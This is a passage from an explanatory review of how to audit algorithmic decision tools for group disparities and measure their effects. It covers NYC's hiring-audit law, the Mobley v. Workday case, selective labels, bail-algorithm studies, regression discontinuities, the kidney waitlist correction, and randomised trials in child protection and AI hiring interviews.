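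Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. In the 13 distinct reports they collected, 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. However, a fifth had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and by November 2024 had found 116 audits, which covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies.

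The shortage of audits does not prove that employers are breaking the law, because the law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer with a bad ratio has a reason to decide that it is not covered, so the published ratios may well be better than typical ones.

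For tools that score applicants, auditors publish the share of each group above the median score, but an employer may interview only the top few per cent. A tool can therefore meet the four-fifths guideline at the median but miss it at the employer's cut-off. The noisier score in the earlier example did this, with its ratio falling from 0.88 to 0.70.

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8, or four-fifths. Suppose another 20 applicants left the question blank. If all were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio is 0.67, and if all were women whom it selected, the ratio is 1. After allowing for missing data, Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could fall below four-fifths.

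Some audits combine results from several employers or jobs, which can even reverse the direction of a gap:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 40 of 400 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 0.50 |
| Employer 2 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Combined | 90 of 500 (18%) | 145 of 500 (29%) | 1.61 |

Group B does worse at both employers but much better in the combined figures, because most of its members applied to the employer that selects more people. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) mentions Stanford research that likewise found a tool can pass an audit in aggregate while systematically screening out some groups.

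Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city agency responsible, covering the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the test calls that reviewers made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency. The agency had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

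According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to start looking for violations that no one had complained about or to find out why complaints are so rare. One likely reason is that rejected applicants seldom know whether software scored their applications, let alone how other applicants fared.

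### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would never publish, but *Mobley v. Workday*, the most closely watched American case over hiring software, has shown that much can still be missing. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after employers using its hiring platform rejected him more than 100 times. The court dismissed his claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let him argue disparate impact, the legal theory that a seemingly neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group.

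In *Derek Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval in May 2025 for applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim of age discrimination. The court found only that the plaintiffs' allegations were plausible enough to justify notifying other applicants about the case. The plaintiffs must still show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the EEOC had earlier supported Mobley, citing guidance on AI and adverse impact that it later deleted.

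Most of the main rulings in 2026 went against Workday. On March 6, Judge Rita Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). In July, the court refused Workday permission to appeal that point immediately.

*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a further order of June 22. Lin allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software picks up signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

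Workday says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. But a federal judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data the plaintiffs wanted, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so the plaintiffs have to build their own evidence.

In September the plaintiffs asked to proceed as a class action. On November 10 Workday opposed the request and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored the great majority of these people, because each employer chooses whether to switch the features on. It adds that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. The court has not ruled and will hear both motions on March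 9, 2027.

Without ages, nobody can calculate even an impact ratio by age. Graduation dates might serve as a substitute. The 2025 order cites an earlier case in which a court told the parties to work out how to use graduation dates to identify older applicants to Google. Like inferred race, these dates would misclassify some people, such as those who took a degree late.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. This is a poor baseline comparison because people join such a lawsuit after employers reject them, so they would report rejections from both kinds of employer whether or not the software was biased. A useful comparison would include all the applicants at each employer, including the successful ones.

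The same problem limits what a long run of rejections can prove. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, more than 356 million applications through Workday and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance of success, about one in 2,600 people who sent 100 applications would get no offers. Real chances vary from person to person, which would make long runs of rejection even more common.

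### Why data on past hires mislead

Even an employer that opened all its files could not show how well its rejected applicants would have done the job, because it sees performance only for the people it hired. The IRS has the same selective labels problem with tax returns it never audits, but it can audit a random sample, while few firms hire at random.

A hiring tool trained without rejected applicants' outcomes can favour the group that past managers discriminated against. Suppose applicants in two groups have identical résumés, and ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. A manager who learns their ability in interviews hires anyone in group A above 60 but anyone in group B only above 80. The hires average 80 in group A and 90 in group B. A model trained on the hires' performance would predict that applicants in group B will perform better than those in group A with the same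 résumé, and would favour them. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) proves more generally that the more biased the manager is against a group, the more the resulting algorithm favours it.

The result depends on what developers train the model to predict. If they train it to predict whom the manager hired, instead of how well the hires performed, it will learn to copy the manager's higher bar for group B. The plaintiffs in the Workday case similarly allege that the software learns what a desirable applicant looks like from employers' existing workforces. Workday disputes this. The favourable result also assumes that performance records are fair, but a manager who sets a higher bar for one group may also give its members worse reviews.

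### Outcome tests and the marginal applicant

An outcome test uses the performance of people who were hired to detect whether an employer held one group to a higher standard. If hires from group B perform better than hires from group A, the employer probably demanded more of group B. This reasoning is correct for marginal hires, those who were only just selected. But employers and auditors usually have averages for all hires, which can suggest that the wrong group faced the higher standard.

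In this example, the employer hires anyone in group A with at least a 55 per cent chance of doing well, but requires 65 per cent from group B:

| Chance of doing well | Group A applicants | Group B applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60, all hired | 20, all hired |
| 65% | none | 40, all hired |
| 55% | 40, all hired | 40, all rejected |
| Average among hires | 76% | 73% |

The employer rejects 40 people from group B who are exactly as promising as 40 people it hires from group A. An outcome test based on averages would wrongly suggest that the employer is too easy on group B, because group A's hires do better on average. Their average is higher only because more of group A's applicants are outstanding, and those applicants would be hired under almost any rule.

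Auditors can estimate the performance of marginal hires if similar applicants go to recruiters who differ in leniency. Suppose a strict recruiter hires 20 of every 100 applicants and 16 of them do well, while a lenient one hires 30 and 21 do well. The ten extra hires produce five extra successes, so about half of the marginal hires succeed, compared with 80 per cent of the strict recruiter's hires. This assumes that the lenient recruiter would have hired everyone the strict one did.

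A test at the margin can still miss a loss to one group. An employer who cannot judge applicants precisely might mark down everyone in group B because the group's average is lower. Economists call this statistical discrimination. If the employer's predictions are accurate on average and it applies the same bar to both groups, marginal hires from each group will perform equally well. But a capable applicant from group B is still less likely to clear the bar than an equally capable one from group A.

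*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) therefore defines discrimination more broadly, as any difference in how decision-makers treat people who would have had the same outcome, whatever the cause of that difference.

### Extrapolating to someone who selects everyone

Arnold and colleagues study bail in New York City, where judges decide whether defendants go home before trial. The legal aim is to release most people while avoiding misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. Judges have the same problem as employers, because nobody can know whether a defendant held in jail would have turned up to court. Arnold and colleagues needed to know what share of all Black defendants, and what share of all white defendants, would commit misconduct if released. They estimated these shares in four steps.

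1. They checked that courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, once they allowed for the court and the time. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants.
2. For each judge, they calculated the share of Black defendants released and the share of those released who committed misconduct. They did the same for white defendants.
3. They plotted one rate against the other across judges. Stricter judges release only the safest defendants, so misconduct tends to rise with the release rate.
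4. They extended the fitted line to a release rate of 100 per cent. A judge who released everyone would leave no outcomes hidden, so the height of the line at that point estimates misconduct among all defendants.

For example, suppose judges who release 60 per cent of a group see 20 per cent misconduct among those released, and judges who release 80 per cent see 28 per cent. Extending a straight line through these two points gives an estimate of 36 per cent misconduct if everyone were released. The actual estimates were 34.6 per cent for white defendants and 43.6 per cent for Black defendants.

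Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Using the misconduct rates, Arnold and colleagues attributed 4.2 points to judges' different treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct, and the rest to differences in risk. Comparing only defendants with similar charges and criminal records would have reduced the 4.2 points to 3.5. That adjustment hides part of the disparity because judges' use of those records can itself disadvantage Black defendants. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) notes that Arnold and colleagues' approach can also separate judges' biases from statistical discrimination.

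Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied the method to software in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021). They trained a model on released defendants to predict misconduct, left race out of its inputs, and set its cut-off to release 73 per cent of defendants, the city's actual rate. The records covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges.

This test needs one more quantity for each race, the share of all defendants whom the algorithm would release and who would then commit misconduct. Extrapolating across judges again gave 22.6 per cent for white defendants and 21.3 per cent for Black defendants. Dividing by the overall misconduct rates shows how the algorithm treats people who would commit misconduct:

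- white defendants: 22.6 / 34.6 = 65 per cent recommended for release
- Black defendants: 21.3 / 43.6 = 49 per cent recommended for release

The gap among defendants who would not commit misconduct was much smaller and not statistically significant. The average of the two gaps, weighted by the number of people in each category, is 7.9 percentage points. Some fairness measures are calculated only for defendants who would not commit misconduct, and an auditor who relied on one could have missed the problem.

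The algorithm's 7.9 points are also well above the 4.2 that Arnold and colleagues estimate for the judges. The comparison is rough because the judges' figure is their most conservative estimate, but it suggests that replacing the judges with this algorithm would have widened the racial gap between equally risky defendants, even though race was not one of the algorithm's inputs.

The method takes the recorded outcome as given. If heavier policing explains some of the higher misconduct rate for Black defendants, the method attributes that disadvantage to a difference in risk rather than to the judge or algorithm.

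### What a hiring version needs

Arnold and colleagues say the method could apply to employers, among other decision-makers. A firm would have to assign applicants to recruiters more or less at random and measure performance the same way for everyone it hires. Recruiters should also affect performance only by choosing whom to hire. If lenient recruiters also train their hires better, the fitted line will be wrong.

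The biggest obstacle is that employers reject most applicants. If a lenient judge releases 80 per cent of defendants and 28 per cent of those released commit misconduct, then without any extrapolation the rate for all defendants must lie between 22 and 42 per cent, depending on what the defendants who were detained would have done. But if a lenient recruiter hires 10 per cent of applicants and 86 per cent of those hired do well, the rate for all applicants could be anything from 9 to 99 per cent.

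A fitted line does not help much in extrapolating from the few applicants hired to all applicants. Suppose a strict recruiter hires 5 per cent of applicants and 90 per cent of those hired do well, while a lenient recruiter hires 10 per cent and 86 per cent of them do well. A straight line through these two points predicts that 14 per cent of all applicants would do well. If the lenient recruiter's success rate were 85 per cent instead, the line would predict minus 5 per cent.

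In the bail study, the correction for selective labels was small. Using only released defendants would have lowered the estimate by 1.2 points. That is reassuring for courts that release nearly three-quarters of defendants, but it is weak evidence that the correction would also be small for an employer that hires one applicant in 20.

The method is more practical at an early stage of hiring where many people get through. For example, an employer might invite half of its applicants to take a skills test and use the test result as the outcome. The audit would then show whether the résumé screen treats people with equal test results alike, but not whether the test predicts good work.

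### A screening rule that looks for missing information

Employers can also reduce the problem by changing whom they interview. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Li, Raymond and Bergman argue that an ordinary screening algorithm keeps choosing applicants who resemble past successes, so it never learns about the kinds of applicant the firm has rarely interviewed. They built an alternative that adds a bonus for uncertainty by ranking applicants on the upper end of their plausible success rates instead of on the best estimate.

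Suppose a firm has interviewed 400 applicants of a familiar type, and 20 per cent were good enough to hire. It has interviewed only ten of an unfamiliar type, and one was good enough. An ordinary algorithm ranks the familiar type higher because 20 per cent is more than 10 per cent. The exploring algorithm ranks each type by the top of its rough 95 per cent range, which is 24 per cent for the familiar type and 29 per cent for the unfamiliar one, so it interviews more of the unfamiliar type.

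If the unfamiliar type's true success rate is 10 per cent, ten more interviews will probably produce one more success. The top of the range then falls to 23 per cent, and the algorithm goes back to choosing the familiar type. If the true rate is 30 per cent, another 20 interviews should bring the total to about seven successes in 30, and the unfamiliar type then ranks above the familiar one even without the bonus, which the ordinary algorithm would never have revealed.

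Li, Raymond and Bergman tested both approaches on past applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They measured quality by the share of applicants selected for interview whom the company would go on to hire. By this measure, both algorithms chose better applicants than the company's own screeners. The ordinary algorithm, which learned from past outcomes without an exploration bonus, selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the screeners did, while the exploring algorithm selected more than the screeners.

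The researchers faced selective labels too, since the company had interviewed only some of the applicants the algorithms picked. One of their checks used differences in leniency among screeners, much as Arnold and colleagues used differences among judges. They also measured quality by the company's own hiring decisions, so if interviewers were biased, the algorithms learned from that bias and the evaluation would not reveal it. The results come from simulations, which are weaker evidence than a trial in which a firm uses the rule to hire.

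The results weaken the argument that an employer must accept a less diverse shortlist to get a better one. In this company, at least, the ordinary algorithm favored familiar applicants partly because it lacked evidence about everyone else.

An employer that does not want to adopt such a rule can instead interview a random sample of the people its software rejects. With about 250 interviews per group, auditors could estimate a success rate near 20 per cent to within 5 percentage points. They could then compare how many capable people the tool rejects in each group, without extrapolating from recruiters who hire almost nobody.

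## Using cut-offs, rule changes and randomised trials to measure effects

An employer that interviews a random sample of the people its software rejects is running a small experiment. It would show how capable those people are, but not how much a job would have improved their lives. To measure the effect of a decision, an evaluator has to compare groups of people who are alike except in how the system treated them. Cut-offs and rule changes sometimes create such groups by accident, and researchers can create them deliberately by assigning people at random.

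### People on either side of a cut-off

The hospital in the health-cost study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its care management programme. Patients just above that line are hardly different from patients just below it, so if they do much better over the next year, the programme is probably the reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity. For a group g, a score R, a cut-off c and an outcome Y:

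effect on g at c = (average Y in g as R approaches c from above) − (average Y in g as R approaches c from below)

Evaluators fit one line to the outcomes above the cut-off and another to those below it, then measure the gap between the lines there. If crossing the cut-off makes a person more likely to get a place but doesn't guarantee it, they divide that gap by the jump in the share of people who get a place.

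Suppose that everyone above the line enrols, and that the outcome is emergency visits per year.

| | Visits just below the line | Visits just above the line | Effect of a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Group B | 1.6 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

Near the cut-off, moving one place from group A to group B would prevent another 0.3 visits a year. Comparing how ill the two groups are at the same score could not show this.

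The estimate applies only to people near the cut-off, so it does not show how the programme affects the sickest patients or someone at the 60th percentile. This matters for omitted groups because a better label might admit patients who now score far below the cut-off, and nobody has observed how the programme affects such patients.

The comparison also fails if people can influence which side of the cut-off they land on. Suppose a housing programme has no effect, and 100 clients score just below its cut-off and 100 just above. Half of the clients on each side would return to a shelter within a year. Caseworkers, who score clients by interview, lift 40 of the neediest clients over the cut-off by adding a point to their scores, and 32 of those 40 would return. The return rate is now 30 per cent just below the cut-off (18 of 60) and 59 per cent just above it (82 of 140), so the programme looks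 harmful. The uneven numbers of clients on the two sides reveal the problem. Evaluators therefore check that the number of people, and their earlier health or income, change smoothly through the cut-off. They need to check each group separately, since caseworkers may help clients from some groups over the cut-off more readily than others.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. Pupils could hardly manipulate the system, which used more than 40 facts from school records to predict whether pupils in grades 6 to 9 would graduate on time. Twice a year, schools received a list that marked each pupil green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). The colours came from a continuous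 score, so two pupils with nearly the same predicted risk could get different labels.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using nearly a decade of data, partly by comparing pupils on either side of the boundaries between labels. They found that its predictions were accurate but found no evidence that it had raised graduation rates.

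It is hard to tell why because, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the department never told schools how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. Schools may have ignored the labels or acted on them without success. A comparison at the boundary would also miss any benefit that reached all pupils equally, for example if a school hired another counsellor because of the list.

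Perdomo and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that differences between schools and districts drive dropout. If so, they say, sending help to whole schools with low graduation rates may work about as well as targeting individual pupils, even if the individual predictions are highly accurate and effective help exists. A pupil in a poor district can therefore be correctly labelled red without benefiting from the label.

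### A known rule as a natural experiment

A standard regression discontinuity uses one score and one cut-off, but many systems combine several conditions. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, extend the idea to almost any rule that researchers can run for themselves. An algorithm can respond only to its inputs, so among people with the same inputs, its decision is unrelated to anything else about them, such as their motivation or unrecorded illness. There is therefore a natural experiment wherever a boundary or built-in lottery leads the rule to treat people with nearly identical inputs differently.

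To find these places, Narita and Yata calculate what they call an approximate propensity score. For someone with inputs x, it is the average chance of selection among all points in a very small ball around x:

p(x) = the limit, as the ball shrinks, of the average of A(x*) over points x* in the ball

Here A(x*) is the rule's probability of selecting someone with inputs x*. A computer can approximate p(x) by altering a person's inputs slightly at random, running the rule on each altered version and averaging the results. If p(x) is 0 or 1, the rule treats everyone with similar inputs the same way, so researchers cannot compare selected and rejected people. If p(x) is 0.4, the rule selects some people with similar inputs and rejects others, and researchers can compare selected and rejected people who have the same p(x).

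Narita and Yata applied the method to American hospitals during the pandemic. The government designated $175 billion for the Covid response and for health providers' lost revenue, and used a formula to decide which hospitals were eligible for relief funding. Eligibility raised a hospital's funding by about $14 million on average. In a simple regression, each extra $1 million was associated with 5.58 more Covid patients in hospital. That could happen even if the funding had no effect, because large hospitals might both receive more money and treat more patients. When Narita and Yata compared hospitals with similar values of p(x), each extra $1 million was associated with between 1.03 and 4.08 fewer patients, depending on the specification. They conclude that the funding had little or no effect on how many patients hospitals treated, and found no clear differences between types of hospital.

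An evaluator interested in omitted groups could run the same calculation for each group. The results would still cover only people whose p(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. The method also requires the exact rule, so outsiders could not apply it to the IRS's confidential audit scores.

### Giving back waiting time for kidneys

Some rule changes affect everyone in a group at once, so there is no cut-off with people on either side to compare. One such change affected the American waiting list for kidneys. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that patients can start to build up waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls below 20 millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. The equations used for this estimate included a race term, which could overstate Black patients' kidney function. One common equation multiplied the estimate by about 1.16 for Black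 patients, so a Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 was recorded at nearly 21 and gained no waiting time.

A race-free equation for estimating kidney function appeared in September 2021, according to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*. In June 2022 the national transplant network required race-neutral estimates for new registrations, but this did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late. A follow-up rule required transplant centres to backdate those patients' waiting time.

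*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 Black patients at one centre were eligible for the correction. Of these, 109 had waiting time restored, with a mean gain of 2.7 years, a median of 1.7 years and a range of one month to 21 years. The change came too late for 61 others, who had already received a transplant, left the list or died.

The remaining 104 patients, 38 per cent of the total, did not have the laboratory records to prove when their kidney function had fallen. Patients who got no time back were also more likely to have only recent blood tests, taken during dialysis. Waiting time already counts from the start of dialysis, so those tests could not move their dates earlier. The correction therefore probably helped least the patients whose doctors had tested them late, who may also have had the worst access to care.

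Backdating does not increase the supply of kidneys, so when one patient moves up the queue, others move down. The study covered only patients eligible for the correction, so it does not show who now waits longer. Patients who wait longer are worse off than under the old rule, but not than on a list that had never used the race term, because they lost only an advantage that the error had given them.

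Shared queues also distort a common way of measuring rule changes, called difference-in-differences:

effect on g = (change in g's average Y) − (change in a comparison group's average Y)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a rise in organ donations. It is valid only if the new rule did not affect the comparison group. Suppose 300 Black patients and 700 others are waiting for 100 kidneys, and a correction raises the number going to Black patients from 27 to 33. Their transplant rate rises from 9 to 11 per cent, while the others' rate falls from 10.4 to 9.6 per cent. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an effect of 2.9 percentage points, which overstates the Black patients' gain by more than 40 per cent and leaves out the other patients' loss. When the groups share a queue, an evaluator should therefore report each group's change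 separately.

### Housing in Allegheny County before and after a new tool

Changes can be hard to interpret even when they are measured separately for each group. In August 2020 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, changed how it prioritises homeless people for housing services. Staff had used a 45-minute interview that tended to give white clients higher risk scores than Black clients. Its new tool uses county records to predict three events over the following year: a stay in jail, a hospital stay for mental health or addiction, and four or more emergency room visits.

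Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, studied 6,542 assessments of single adults. The table gives the share that led to a place with a housing provider, though a place doesn't guarantee a home.

| | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black clients | 14.5% | 19.5% | +5.0 |
| White clients | 17.6% | 23.3% | +5.7 |
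| Gap (points) | 3.1 | 3.8 | +0.7 |

Both groups did better after the change, and the measured gap between them barely moved. If we treat the assessments as independent, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the gap runs from −3.4 to +4.8 points, so the gap could have closed completely or more than doubled.

The pandemic also changed the county's services at about the time the tool arrived, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. Pennsylvania's stay-at-home order began in March 2020 and ended in the county that September. The county changed its programmes to reduce the number of people without housing, and service rates rose for both races while the order was in force. The tool may have contributed nothing to the 5-point increase for Black clients, or the increase might have been smaller without it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions hold only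 if nothing else relevant to decisions changed when the tool arrived.

The remaining gap between white and Black clients appeared among those who took a survey, with no significant gap among clients assessed by the model alone. When the county has too little data on a client, staff ask a short set of survey questions and use the higher of the survey and model scores, so the survey can raise a client's priority but not lower it. White clients tended to have less county data, and staff gave the survey to 24.5 per cent of them, compared with 11.8 per cent of Black clients. Among clients who took it, 30.0 per cent of white clients and 15.4 per cent of Black clients got a place.

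This does not prove that the survey disadvantages Black clients. Only 399 assessments used it, and white clients were more likely to meet other conditions for housing, such as long-term homelessness. The researchers disclose that one of them led the tool's development, which gave them a stake in the result. Their finding was still unfavourable to the tool, because its score treated the races alike but did not produce equal access to housing.

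### A randomised trial in child protection

Random assignment keeps other events from distorting the comparison, because an event such as a pandemic affects both groups in a trial. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a randomised trial with child protection teams in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigate about 30 per cent. Missing a case can leave a child in danger, and an unnecessary investigation can traumatise a family.

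The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services, and did not use race or what the caller had just reported. Between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer randomly decided for each household whether the team could see the score, and children kept their assignment if someone reported them again. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

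Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with statewide hospital records, which neither the tool nor the teams had access to. They counted six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the report, and combined them into an index of harm. The confidence intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Without the score | Effect of access to the score | 95% confidence interval |
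|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.050 | −0.099 to −0.001 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | −0.071 to +0.003 |
| Children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | −1.5 to −0.3 points |

All six kinds of visit became less frequent. The evidence that the score helped children on average is fairly good but not overwhelming, because the result for the index is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046) and the 21 per cent fall in injuries is just short of significance (p = 0.068). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the index or the test of the worst 1 per cent.

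With the score available, investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without it. The teams did not carry out more investigations or investigate high-scoring children more often, so they seem to have chosen better which children to investigate. In their notes, the teams also paid more attention to custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. Having the history summarised may have left the workers more time to think about the current report.

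### Who gained in the child protection trial

Without the score, Black, Hispanic and low-income children and girls had higher levels of harm than other children. Access to the score reduced these gaps by an estimated 50 to 80 per cent, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Estimated harm also fell in the groups that had less of it, so the narrower gaps were not the result of more harm to those children. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint test of the four reductions, but Grimon and Mills withdrew it after finding that it came from a software error.

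A change in a gap is harder to measure than an average effect because it is the difference between two effects, and one of them is often estimated from a small group. Only 170 of the children in the trial, under 4 per cent, were Black. If precision depends only on the number of children, the standard error for Black children alone would be about 0.13. The score's benefit to them would have had to be about five times the average benefit for the trial to reliably distinguish it from chance.

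Grimon and Mills also ask what a policymaker should believe after seeing these estimates. They first assume that all changes in a gap, from a 200 per cent reduction to a 200 per cent increase, are equally likely, then update that assumption with the data. For Hispanic children, low-income children and girls, this mostly rules out the gap having widened. A policymaker who began with good reason to expect harm would need more evidence.

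Grimon and Mills found that, among children with below-median risk scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than others when teams could not see the score. The rates were similar when teams could see it. A drop that large is hard to dismiss, but some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children, and siblings share a single decision. Across all Black children, the estimated drop was 13 points and imprecise. They found no sign that low-scoring Black children came to more harm as a result, though their sample was too small to rule it out.

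The benefits might have disappeared under full automation. Grimon and Mills simulated investigating the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. This would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did on their own, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those groups.

The county can investigate only a limited number of families, so the score could have helped some children in the trial by drawing attention away from others. Grimon and Mills tested whether children in the control group fared worse on days when teams could see the score for a larger share of other families. They found no evidence of this, but their confidence intervals were wide.

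### Trials of AI in hiring

Hiring trials can be much larger. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025). The main results compare the 53,660 applications assigned directly to one kind of interviewer, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes. They exclude applicants who were given a choice, because people who prefer an AI interviewer may differ from those who don't.

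AI interviews raised job offers by 12 per cent, the number of people starting work by 18 per cent and the number still employed after 30 days by 17 per cent. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. Jabarian and Henkel add in the 2026 version of their paper that the people hired were no less productive. These are averages over all applicants, so a smaller group could still have been worse off.

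Part of an increase in offers may also come at the expense of applicants in the other half of a trial. Suppose a firm has 200 vacancies and offers 106 to applicants interviewed by AI and 94 to an equal number interviewed by people. AI interviews appear to raise offers by 13 per cent, but the firm would still make 200 offers if it used AI for every interview. The gain is more likely to be real where an employer is struggling to fill its posts.

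Two other experiments measured effects by sex, and both found that AI changed who remained candidates as well as how they were judged. In the first, reported in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web design job and told some applicants that AI would assess them and others that a hiring team would. Telling applicants about the AI narrowed the gap between men's and women's completion rates by 36 per cent, both because more women finished their applications and because fewer men did. The narrower gap therefore overstates how much women gained.

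They then asked people in the technology industry to score the applications. When these assessors could see applicants' names, they gave women substantially lower scores than men, but not when the names were hidden. Showing each applicant's AI score removed the gap even with the names visible. Across both stages, AI increased women's share of the top tenth of applicants by 160 per cent.

The second experiment, reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), found effects in opposite directions. Avery, Ip and colleagues randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs to different kinds of interview. Applicants asked to record answers on a website, with no interviewer present, were 45 percentage points less likely to continue than those who faced no interview. A live online interview reduced continuation by 17 points, although only 94 people were assigned to one. Women were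 5.1 points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. In a separate survey experiment, people saw this format as less fair and expected more competition.

Recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the completed interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on a shortlist based on the AI scores than on one based on the recruiters' scores, and the share of applicants from under-represented racial minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic people, was over 7 points higher. The AI scores also predicted applicants' employment and seniority a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did.

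An evaluator who studied only the scoring would conclude that automation helped women, but studying only the interview format would suggest that it hurt them. An employer could use the AI scoring without the recorded interviews, if the tool works as well on live ones. The accuracy finding deserves some caution because later employment reflects other employers' decisions, including any discrimination by them.

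### Staff who override the score

A trial or a cut-off measures the combined effect of a system and the people who use it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an earlier child protection tool in Allegheny County. The county labels the highest-risk cases "mandatory" investigations, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating, but staff investigated only 66 per cent of these cases.

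Some of the overrides were good decisions. A technical fault had caused the tool to show wrong scores for some families. When the mandatory label was a mistake, staff, who still had access to the original records and the details of the call, followed it only 57 per cent of the time. An evaluator who assumed that staff obeyed every label would have overstated both the benefits of the tool and the harm from its errors.

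Overrides can also create a disparity that is not in the score, which an audit of the scores alone would miss. In Allegheny County, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the county adopted the tool, and there was no sign that staff followed mandatory labels less often for one race. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast this with research on bail in Kentucky, where judges more often overrode low and moderate risk scores when the defendant was Black.

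For the same reason, correcting a score may not help the group it was meant to help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that building a social preference into a prediction can backfire, because staff who do not share the preference may ignore the prediction altogether.

### Trials that change how staff respond

The design of a trial can affect how much attention staff give a score. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, examine a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw defendants' risk scores only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently might ignore the scores even when they are shown.

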